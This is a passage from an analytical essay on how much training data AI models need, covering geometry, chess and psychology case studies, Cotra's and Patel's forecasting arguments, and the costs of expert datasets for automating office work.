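| 1/8 | 1.2 million | 42 | 0.539 | 78% |
| 1/4 | 2.4 million | 85 | 0.526 | 88% |
| 1/2 | 4.8 million | 169 | 0.517 | 94% |
| All | 9.6 million | 338 | 0.509 | 100% |

A sixteenth of the data produced two-thirds of the improvement. The gain from doubling the data fell from 0.016 to 0.008 over three further doublings, which corresponds to a data exponent of about one-third. If that trend continued, adding participants without limit would lower the loss by only about another 0.03. This is a rough estimate from four rounded numbers, but it agrees with Oh and Gobet's conclusion that more participants of the same kind would add little.

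Human choices are also noisy training examples. If someone chooses an option 70% of the time, a model needs many observations to learn that probability, and it still can't predict every choice. An invoice has a fixed correct record, so Centaur's ten million choices are a poor estimate of how many invoices a developer needs.

Every sample that Oh and Gobet used included all 160 experiments, so they did not measure the value of adding new experiments, which could be large. All 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Plenty of data on the familiar experiments was not enough to make the models reliable on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a developer who already has hundreds of invoices from each supplier would probably gain more from adding invoices from new suppliers than from adding another hundred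 from each existing one.

### Geometry with and without a pretrained model

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, proves geometry theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to work out what follows from a diagram. If the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram (called an auxiliary construction), such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again.

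Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model from scratch. It has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so the researchers generated their own in four steps:

1. A program produced nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions.
2. The symbolic engine deduced everything it could from each set.
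3. For each conclusion, the program traced back the steps and conditions that the proof needed.
4. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, the program presented that point as an auxiliary construction for the model to learn.

This ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were unique. Each unique proof took about four minutes of processor time, and nobody had to write or label any of them. The researchers pretrained the model on all 100 million, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million that contained auxiliary constructions.

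The 9 million examples are therefore a poor guide to fine-tuning a general language model, because they were used in the second stage of training a small network that had never learned English or mathematics from ordinary text. The full dataset was also large for this network. More than 90% of the training sequences had fewer than 200 tokens. If the average was 100, the 100 million proofs contained 10 billion tokens, over three times the 3 billion that the rule of twenty tokens per parameter gives.

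Trinh and colleagues did try less data, and tested each version on 30 olympiad problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with construction rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry trained only on the 9 million proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the final fine-tuning | 23 |
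| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The language model trained on all the data added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone, and a model trained on a fifth of the data added seven. The other 80 million proofs helped, but most of the benefit came without them. The test had only 30 problems, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The smallest sample still contained about 20 million proofs, so the experiment didn't test whether one million would have been enough.

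A later system shows how much the starting model matters. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues started with InternThinker-32B, a language model that could already reason. They fine-tuned it on 7,000 demonstrations of using a symbolic engine, then used reinforcement learning on 6,000 generated problems, adjusting the difficulty as the model improved. The resulting system, InternGeometry, solved 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems. AlphaGeometry's successor solved 42, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Zhao and colleagues put that system's training set at 300 million examples, about 23,000 times as many as they used.

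The systems differ in more than pretraining. InternGeometry's symbolic engine has a larger library of theorems, and the system was allowed up to 256 attempts per problem, of up to 200 steps each. According to the AlphaGeometry2 paper, two of that system's failures involved techniques its engine lacked. Those are the only two problems that InternGeometry solved and AlphaGeometry2 didn't, so the better engine could account for the whole lead. The figure of 13,000 also leaves out the model's repeated attempts during reinforcement learning and the training of a separate model to translate ordinary geometry problems for the engine.

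Because of these differences, 23,000 can't be used as a measure of what pretraining saves. But InternGeometry shows that a capable model can reach this level with thousands of geometry examples. Most likely, it already knew a good deal of geometry and mainly had to learn to work with the engine through long proofs. AlphaGeometry needed millions of examples at least partly because of its starting point.

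Researchers also have little reason to look for the smallest sufficient dataset when examples are easy to generate, so they often produce very large ones whether or not the model needs them. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that another system, TongGeometry, extracted 6 billion problems from more than 100 million generated diagrams.

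### Fifteen billion chess moves

Most strong chess programs examine many possible continuations before they move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could play well without this search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates from about 530 million positions.

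"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on estimates of each move's chance of winning, instead of adapting a pretrained language model. The input is a short code for the position and a move, and the output is one of 128 ranges for the chance of winning. To play, the program evaluates every legal move and chooses the best. The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles.

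Stockfish took a twentieth of a second to compute each value. That adds up to about 8,900 days on one processor, but many processors can share the work. No chess expert had to label anything.

At 79 tokens per example, this dataset contains about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than 200 times the 5.4 billion that the rule of twenty tokens per parameter gives for the largest network. However, the network learns to predict only one value from each example, not every token in it. Counting just those values, the dataset still has 57 per parameter. Many of the examples are also closely related, since each position contributes about 29 of them, one for each legal move.

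Ruoss and colleagues also trained on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. With 10,000 games, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, even though those games provide roughly 15 million move values. The overfitting disappeared at 100,000 games, and puzzle accuracy was higher still at 1 million. Tens of millions of examples can be too few even for a tiny network learning a difficult task from scratch. Chess is hard to learn from examples because almost every game soon reaches a new position, and moving one piece can change the best move.

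Ruoss and colleagues didn't test how many positions a pretrained language model would need. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general OpenAI model, solved 66.5% of the same puzzles, so ordinary pretraining can teach a fair amount of chess. Fine-tuning might close the remaining gap with far fewer than 15 billion values.

| System | Starting point | Training data | Source of the answers | Result with less data |
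|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Pretrained, 70 billion parameters | About 10 million choices | People in published experiments | Two-thirds of the gain with 1/16 of the data, in a 14-billion-parameter model |
| AlphaGeometry | From scratch, 151 million parameters | 100 million proofs | Symbolic engine | 21 problems solved instead of 25, with 1/5 of the data |
| InternGeometry | Pretrained, 32 billion parameters | 7,000 demonstrations and 6,000 problems | Models and a symbolic engine | Not available |
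| Chess model | From scratch, up to 270 million parameters | 15.3 billion move values | Stockfish | Overfitting at about 15 million values, with higher accuracy as data grew |

The two systems trained from scratch used by far the most data, and in both cases a program supplied the answers. These systems alone can't show whether they used so much because they had no pretraining or because the data was easy to produce. The smaller runs help, because they show that the chess networks did need more than 15 million values to avoid overfitting, while Centaur could have achieved most of its improvement with far fewer choices. Zhang and colleagues' loss was still falling at the end of their 25 million translation pairs, but much more slowly than at the beginning.

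### Adding specialist data during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can add data that would otherwise be rare in it. This approach is called specialised pretraining, and the earlier argument that relying on fine-tuning alone requires a larger model comes from 2026 experiments with it. The researchers mixed a small specialist dataset into general web text from the start, repeating it many times, and then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset as usual.

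They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The three specialist datasets covered music notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry, with about 300 million tokens each. In the main runs, the specialist data made up 0.1% to 5% of the mixture. The table compares the results with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Its last column shows the share of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model's advantage that the smaller specialised model recovered.

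| Specialist data | Reduction in final loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the 3-billion model's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The smaller model beat the larger one only on mathematical proofs, although it came close on music. The reduction of up to 1.75 times was in pretraining tokens, not specialist examples, since both methods used the same specialist dataset. Specialised pretraining made better use of that dataset, but the experiments didn't measure how much smaller the dataset could have been.

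The benefit was larger when the task was less familiar. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the researchers reduced the share of Japanese in the general pretraining text from 10% to 0.1%. The advantage of including translation pairs from the start rose from about 2% to about 5%.

Mixing specialist data into pretraining seems to help by limiting memorisation. During ordinary fine-tuning, loss on unseen specialist text began to rise after about five passes. When music made up 5% of the pretraining data, the model was trained on it 33 times before fine-tuning, yet it then overfitted less than a model first trained on that data during fine-tuning. The general text around each specialist example apparently kept the model from fitting it too closely.

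This protection was weaker for small datasets. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the data only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it from the start. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even when the data was added that late. Ten thousand invoices of 1,000 tokens each contain 10 million tokens, between those two sizes, so including them from the start would probably not help.

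Cost is a bigger obstacle. The researchers estimated that pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model would become cheaper than fine-tuning and running a 3-billion-parameter one after about a trillion tokens of use, or a billion invoices at 1,000 tokens each.

### When a large dataset covers many tasks

A dataset can contain millions of examples without having many for any one task. The Psych-101 training set averages about 60,000 choices for each of its 160 experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes the successor dataset, Psych-201, as having 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people across hundreds of experiments. If it covered 400 experiments, the average would be about 65,000 responses per experiment, and most of the growth would have come from adding experiments.

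The same calculation applies to the post-training data for a general assistant. Suppose a company uses 30 million examples to teach 1,000 tasks. An even split gives each task 30,000. If mathematics and programming take up 90% of the set, the other 998 tasks share 3 million examples, or about 3,000 each. Real datasets can also be uneven. About 70% of the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 are mathematics, which leaves roughly 360,000 for code and science combined.

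The average number of examples per task can understate how much relevant data the model gets, because tasks overlap. An assistant that learns to extract dates from contracts and totals from receipts will need fewer examples to learn to read invoices. But the average can also overstate the variety of the data if, as in OpenThoughts3, many of the examples are different answers to the same question.

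Thirty million invoice-reading examples would be a thousand times the average number of examples per task in the hypothetical assistant's dataset. A developer using a general assistant as a guide should compare the number of invoices with the assistant's training examples for similar document-reading tasks, not with the size of its whole post-training set.

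## What the data requirement means for forecasts of automation

If an AI model could learn any office task from enough examples, how quickly AI took over office work would depend on how quickly people could supply them. If a bookkeeper needs five minutes to check an invoice, checking 1,000 invoices takes one person about two weeks, and checking 10 million takes about 420 working years. A small firm could produce 1,000 examples in a month, but if every task needed 10 million, automating each one would be a major project.

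Longer tasks make the data requirement harder to meet. A product launch might take six months, so 1,000 complete examples would contain at least 500 years of work. A forecast therefore has to include both how many examples a model needs and how long each one lasts.

### Cotra's data assumptions

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her middle estimate for the model's size was 3 × 10^14 parameters. She assumed the number of data points grows as the 0.8 power of the model's size, which gave about 10^13 data points.

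A data point here is one useful piece of feedback. A model predicting text gets one with every token, but a model managing a project might have to act for weeks before anyone could tell whether it had done well. The horizon length, H, is the number of seconds the model has to act for each data point. Running the model takes about 10^16 operations per second, so training takes roughly

10^13 × 10^16 × H = H × 10^29 operations

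Cotra didn't know which horizon would apply, so she gave each range of horizons a probability of being the cheapest route. Those probabilities added up to 65%. The other 35% covered different approaches and the possibility that no approach would work.

| Horizon | Time per data point | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 15% |

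Long examples take more compute in this framework because the model has to run for the whole length of each one. Cotra treated the cost of obtaining the data as negligible compared with the cost of that compute. She expected that data and training environments would not hold AI back, though she was far from certain. One commenter on her report argued that people who disagree can still use the framework by replacing its forecast of falling compute requirements with a forecast of data collection.

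### Applying the transfer law to long tasks

Pretraining could reduce the cost of long horizons if a model learned most of what it needed from short tasks. After Hernandez and colleagues published their transfer law in 2021, Rohin Shah used it in a comment on Cotra's report to estimate the saving:

1. Let one unit be the compute needed to train the 3 × 10^14-parameter model on 10^13 short data points. If each data point lasts 10^7 times as long, training from scratch takes 10^7 units.
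2. Make the model c times larger and pretrain it on short tasks. It needs c^0.8 times as much short data, and each data point costs c times as much to process, so pretraining takes c^1.8 units.
3. Require the pretraining to be worth 10^13 long data points. The transfer law then gives the number of long data points the developer still has to supply, which is 7.74 × 10^17 × c^−2.1.
4. Add the compute for both stages, c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−2.1, and find the value of c that makes the total smallest.

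The best value is 1,163. Total compute falls about 16-fold, from 10^7 units to about 6 × 10^5. The model still needs about 3 × 10^11 long data points by the formula in step 3, which is 3% of the original number but ten thousand times as many as thirty million.

If a short data point lasts one second, each long one takes about 1.4 years of full-time work. Supplying 3 × 10^11 long ones would take everyone alive about fifty years, so the model would have to generate nearly all of this experience through its own attempts.

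Shah called the calculation "super bogus". He saw no reason why constants measured on Python code should apply to a transformative task, and he doubted the law would hold for such large models. The enlarged model would be more than a hundred million times the size of any model Hernandez and colleagues trained. Shah had already expected pretraining to save a couple of orders of magnitude, so the result barely changed his forecast.

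The arithmetic also undercounts the compute for long data points. A model c times larger takes c times as much compute to process each one, but step 4 applies this factor only to pretraining. With the correction, the second term becomes 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−1.1, and the best model is about 10,000 times larger. The total is then about 4.5 × 10^7 units, more than four times the total for training from scratch. With the law's constants for pretraining on text and code, the corrected total is about 4 × 10^6 units, 2.5 times less than training from scratch. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether pretraining reduces the compute needed to learn long tasks, because the answer depends on which set of Python constants we use.

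### How the horizon assumption has held up

Multiplying the data requirement by the length of the task probably overestimates the data needed. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* explains that developers can do most of the training on short tasks, or start with easy versions and make them harder. Someone learning to run a company also gets useful feedback long before the annual accounts. Epoch's researcher describes this conclusion as weak, partly because a task's horizon length is hard to measure.

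Recent models provide a rough test. For a model with 5 trillion parameters to learn tasks that take a person a day, Cotra's rule would require about 4 × 10^11 data points. If each attempt used a million tokens, which Ord considered plausible for the longest tasks of 2025, training would take 4 × 10^17 tokens. That is over 1,000 times the size of a 300-trillion-token pretraining set, and far more than any developer could have afforded. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, models were already close to handling day-long tasks in early 2026, so they must have learned much of what those tasks require from shorter ones.

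The day-long figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents and rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR (2026) warns that its "time horizon" is not the length of time an AI can work independently. The time horizon also differs from Cotra's horizon length, which describes feedback during training. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later.

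The horizon mattered less to Cotra's forecast than her assumption about algorithms. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Astral Codex Ten puts the actual improvement at 200% a year. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 for human-level AI with the measured growth rates.

### Patel's case that every skill needs its own data

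In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that models have become little more efficient at learning from it. If so, automating a new kind of work means collecting a new dataset. According to the recorded version of the essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though it would be 100,000-fold at 20 trillion tokens and a millionfold at 200 trillion.

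Larger models learn more from each token, but not enough to close a gap of 100,000 times, if the corrected pretraining law holds well beyond the models it was fitted to. Under that law, a compute-optimal model would need at best about seven times less data to reach the same loss. Patel calculates a reduction of only about ten times, even for an infinitely large model.

However, nobody has to repeat pretraining for each job. Patel's more important point for automation is that a pretrained model still needs far more data than an educated person to learn one more skill. A programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors, but AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and marking guides, even for work as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel points out that the companies supplying this data earn billions of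 dollars a year.

That spending shows how much data AI companies choose to buy, which may be much more than a usable model needs. A company that can spread the cost over billions of sessions has good reason to keep buying data long after returns start to diminish. Google's ad classifier and the mathematics models trained on about a thousand solutions needed very little data to improve. But the classifier still fell well short of the experts, so it doesn't refute Patel's claim about expert-level work.

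Patel also cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He reasons that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't see its training methods, so data must be driving progress. This is weaker evidence, because engineers who change jobs can take training methods with them.

Patel thinks training a model to do common white-collar tasks can be profitable even if it is hugely wasteful, because every copy of the model then has the skill. He is more doubtful about jobs that regularly produce unfamiliar problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026. He had argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in building in skills one by one beforehand.

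### What people learn before they start

A LessWrong post from about the same time argues that most such comparisons are unfair to AI. It responds to other writers, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects that much better learning algorithms are possible. Its main premise is that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and how people behave. The equivalent for AI would be fine-tuning a pretrained model, so it makes little sense to compare the teenager with a network that starts from random weights.

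An experiment by Dubey and colleagues in 2018 supports this premise. They altered a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise objects such as ladders and monsters by sight. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty when the main visual cues were hidden. Much of their apparent speed at learning the original game came from what they already knew.

The post also estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as 40 trillion tokens of text contain. Patel and Byrnes both object that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people, despite missing nearly all of that information. This is a good reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning. Their objection doesn't undermine the point about driving lessons, because blind children also spend years learning about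 the world before anyone teaches them a trade.

The post also attributes part of the gap to brain size. Counting each synapse as one parameter, it estimates that the brain is about 15 times the size of one of the largest AI models. Under the corrected pretraining law, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger could let it reach the same loss with about a quarter of the data, so size accounts for only a small part of the gap.

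Byrnes raised a stronger objection in the comments. If prior experience were the whole explanation, a developer could give a general learning algorithm 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in thirty hours. No existing algorithm can do this. The post's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving experience. Even if that guess is right, two years is far more than thirty hours, so prior learning seems to explain much of the gap but not all.

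The post's conclusion about jobs is close to Patel's. Even if AI always needed 100 times as much data as a person, a company could pay for training once and then run as many copies as it liked. People would keep an advantage where automating the work costs more than their wages and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

### Uneven data and uneven abilities

If each skill needs its own data, models should be best at the tasks with the most data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that this has happened. Early language models were good at recipes and news summaries, which are plentiful on the web, and bad at mathematics and programming. Models improved at programming when developers made better use of public code, which includes 28 million repositories and records of the changes and discussions behind each program. They improved at mathematics when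 developers gathered specialised datasets, one with up to a trillion tokens.

Computers can also often check answers in programming and mathematics. Developers can therefore generate new examples and use reinforcement learning, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the progress came from existing data. A better test would be a field with plenty of recorded work that is hard to check automatically, or one with little recorded work that is easy to check. Chess is an example of the second kind, since Stockfish could produce 15 billion move values on demand.

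The same essay says that developers would already have superhuman models if they had superhuman data. If human data limited how capable models could become, that would matter a great deal for forecasts. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can already produce training data better than anything people have written. A lack of human examples is therefore a smaller obstacle where outputs can be checked reliably.

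Benchmarks can obscure this unevenness. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to a popular test. A model may therefore score highly because its developer bought such data, yet still struggle with neighbouring tasks.

### Whether better algorithms would remove the need

Forethought accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods could require millions of recorded attempts, or trajectories, for every job, and that collecting them could take years or decades. It expects AI companies to avoid this data collection by automating AI research first. The automated researchers would then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

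This argument depends on AI being able to take over AI research with today's methods, which need a lot of data. Forethought says that a shortage of data could significantly delay this step. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If reinforcement learning doesn't generalise well, developers may have to build training data for most parts of the research process. The essay's optimistic forecast for automating other jobs therefore applies only once AI has overcome the data shortage in research.

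The automated researchers would also have to find the better algorithm. Human brains learn this efficiently, so it is possible, and Forethought lists several routes to it, including learning from material in the prompt, which is already much more efficient than training. But it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far. Forethought thinks much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which would make past trends a poor guide to progress without new data.

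The algorithm would then have to work on jobs it wasn't designed for. There is better evidence that an algorithm can do this. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots.

Finally, the companies would need real examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. How many examples that provides depends on the task. At 40 hours a week, the group would record about 680,000 hours:

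| Length of one example | Complete examples in four months |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 million |
| 1 day | 85,000 |
| 1 month | 4,000 |
| 1 year | 0 |

For invoices, this would be enough data even for today's methods. For month-long projects, 4,000 examples might be enough to fine-tune a model that already had most of the skills, but not to teach a model an unfamiliar profession. Four months is too short to produce a complete example of a year-long job, however many people take part, so the model would have to learn those jobs from fragments or older records.

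Companies might also refuse to share recordings that could help their competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay for the data in shares, or fine-tune a model that only the company that supplied the data may use. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid advance in AI research. Exclusive deals would slow this, because every company would have to supply enough data for its own model.

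Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued a few months earlier that a more efficient algorithm can't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. For most work, the available text describes the task or gives advice about it, but doesn't record the steps. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI company could record the missing steps, as Forethought proposes. Reed and Forethought agree that AI needs data from real workplaces, but disagree about how hard it will be to get.

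Recordings of people at work may not provide enough data to automate some jobs. A video of a negotiation shows how the other side responded to one offer, but not how it would have responded to a different one. Reed argues that this kind of information exists only once someone acts in a real market, and that a simulation can't supply preferences nobody has yet revealed. Automatic checks can also be misleading. Reed reports that maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench. These problems hardly affect a model that reads invoices, because a bookkeeper can check its answers against the document. They could slow the automation of sales, management and politics even if AI learned as efficiently as people do.

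### What a dataset for one job costs

Expert data can cost far more than the compute used for training. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. At that price, the 600 examples behind SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. The 140,000 examples behind MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, would cost $14 million, compared with about $500,000 for compute.

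The $100 per example is an assumption, and developers can often get examples more cheaply from another model. But even at $10 per example, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the compute for SkyRL-SQL and 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1. Zhu and Kang also estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of training the leading models. This comparison is less convincing because it compares the companies' entire revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a few models.

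The estimate below uses three prices: $2.50 for five minutes of a bookkeeper's time at $30 an hour, the $100 figure from Zhu and Kang, and $4,000 for a 40-hour project at $100 an hour.

| Examples | Checked invoices, $2.50 each | Expert answers, $100 each | Week-long projects, $4,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $100,000 | $4 million |
| 100,000 | $250,000 | $10 million | $400 million |
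| 10 million | $25 million | $1 billion | $40 billion |

Compute would add little to the cost of fine-tuning on the invoices. Training a 70-billion-parameter model for one pass over 10 million invoices of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^21 operations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would cost about $6,000.

The last column also gives a rough price for reinforcement learning environments. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds them, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a model. A thousand such environments would cost about $4 million, which an AI company could easily afford for a common job.

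Each additional dollar spent on data also improves the model less as the dataset grows. Zhang and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.15 for translation into German, which means that going from 100,000 examples to 10 million halves the reducible loss. At $100 per example, the additional data would cost $990 million.

Whether a dataset is worth its cost depends on how many people do the work. If AI replaced workers who earn $50,000 a year, and running it cost nothing, 1,000 expert answers would pay for themselves within a year by replacing 2 workers. A set of 100,000 answers would need to replace 200 workers, and a set of 10 million would need to replace 20,000. The savings could justify even the largest dataset in large occupations, but not in many specialised jobs. A high data requirement would therefore delay automation most in small occupations.

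The effect on the whole economy could be much larger. If office work consisted of 1,000 separate tasks, collecting 1,000 expert answers for each would cost $100 million. At 100,000 answers each, the total would be $10 billion, a few years' revenue for an industry that earns several billion dollars a year. At 10 million each, it would be $1 trillion, and data would hold back automation for decades unless the industry grew enormously or examples became much cheaper, both of which could happen. Related tasks can share examples, and a model trained on a few thousand human labels can label millions more, as Google's model did for offensive ads.
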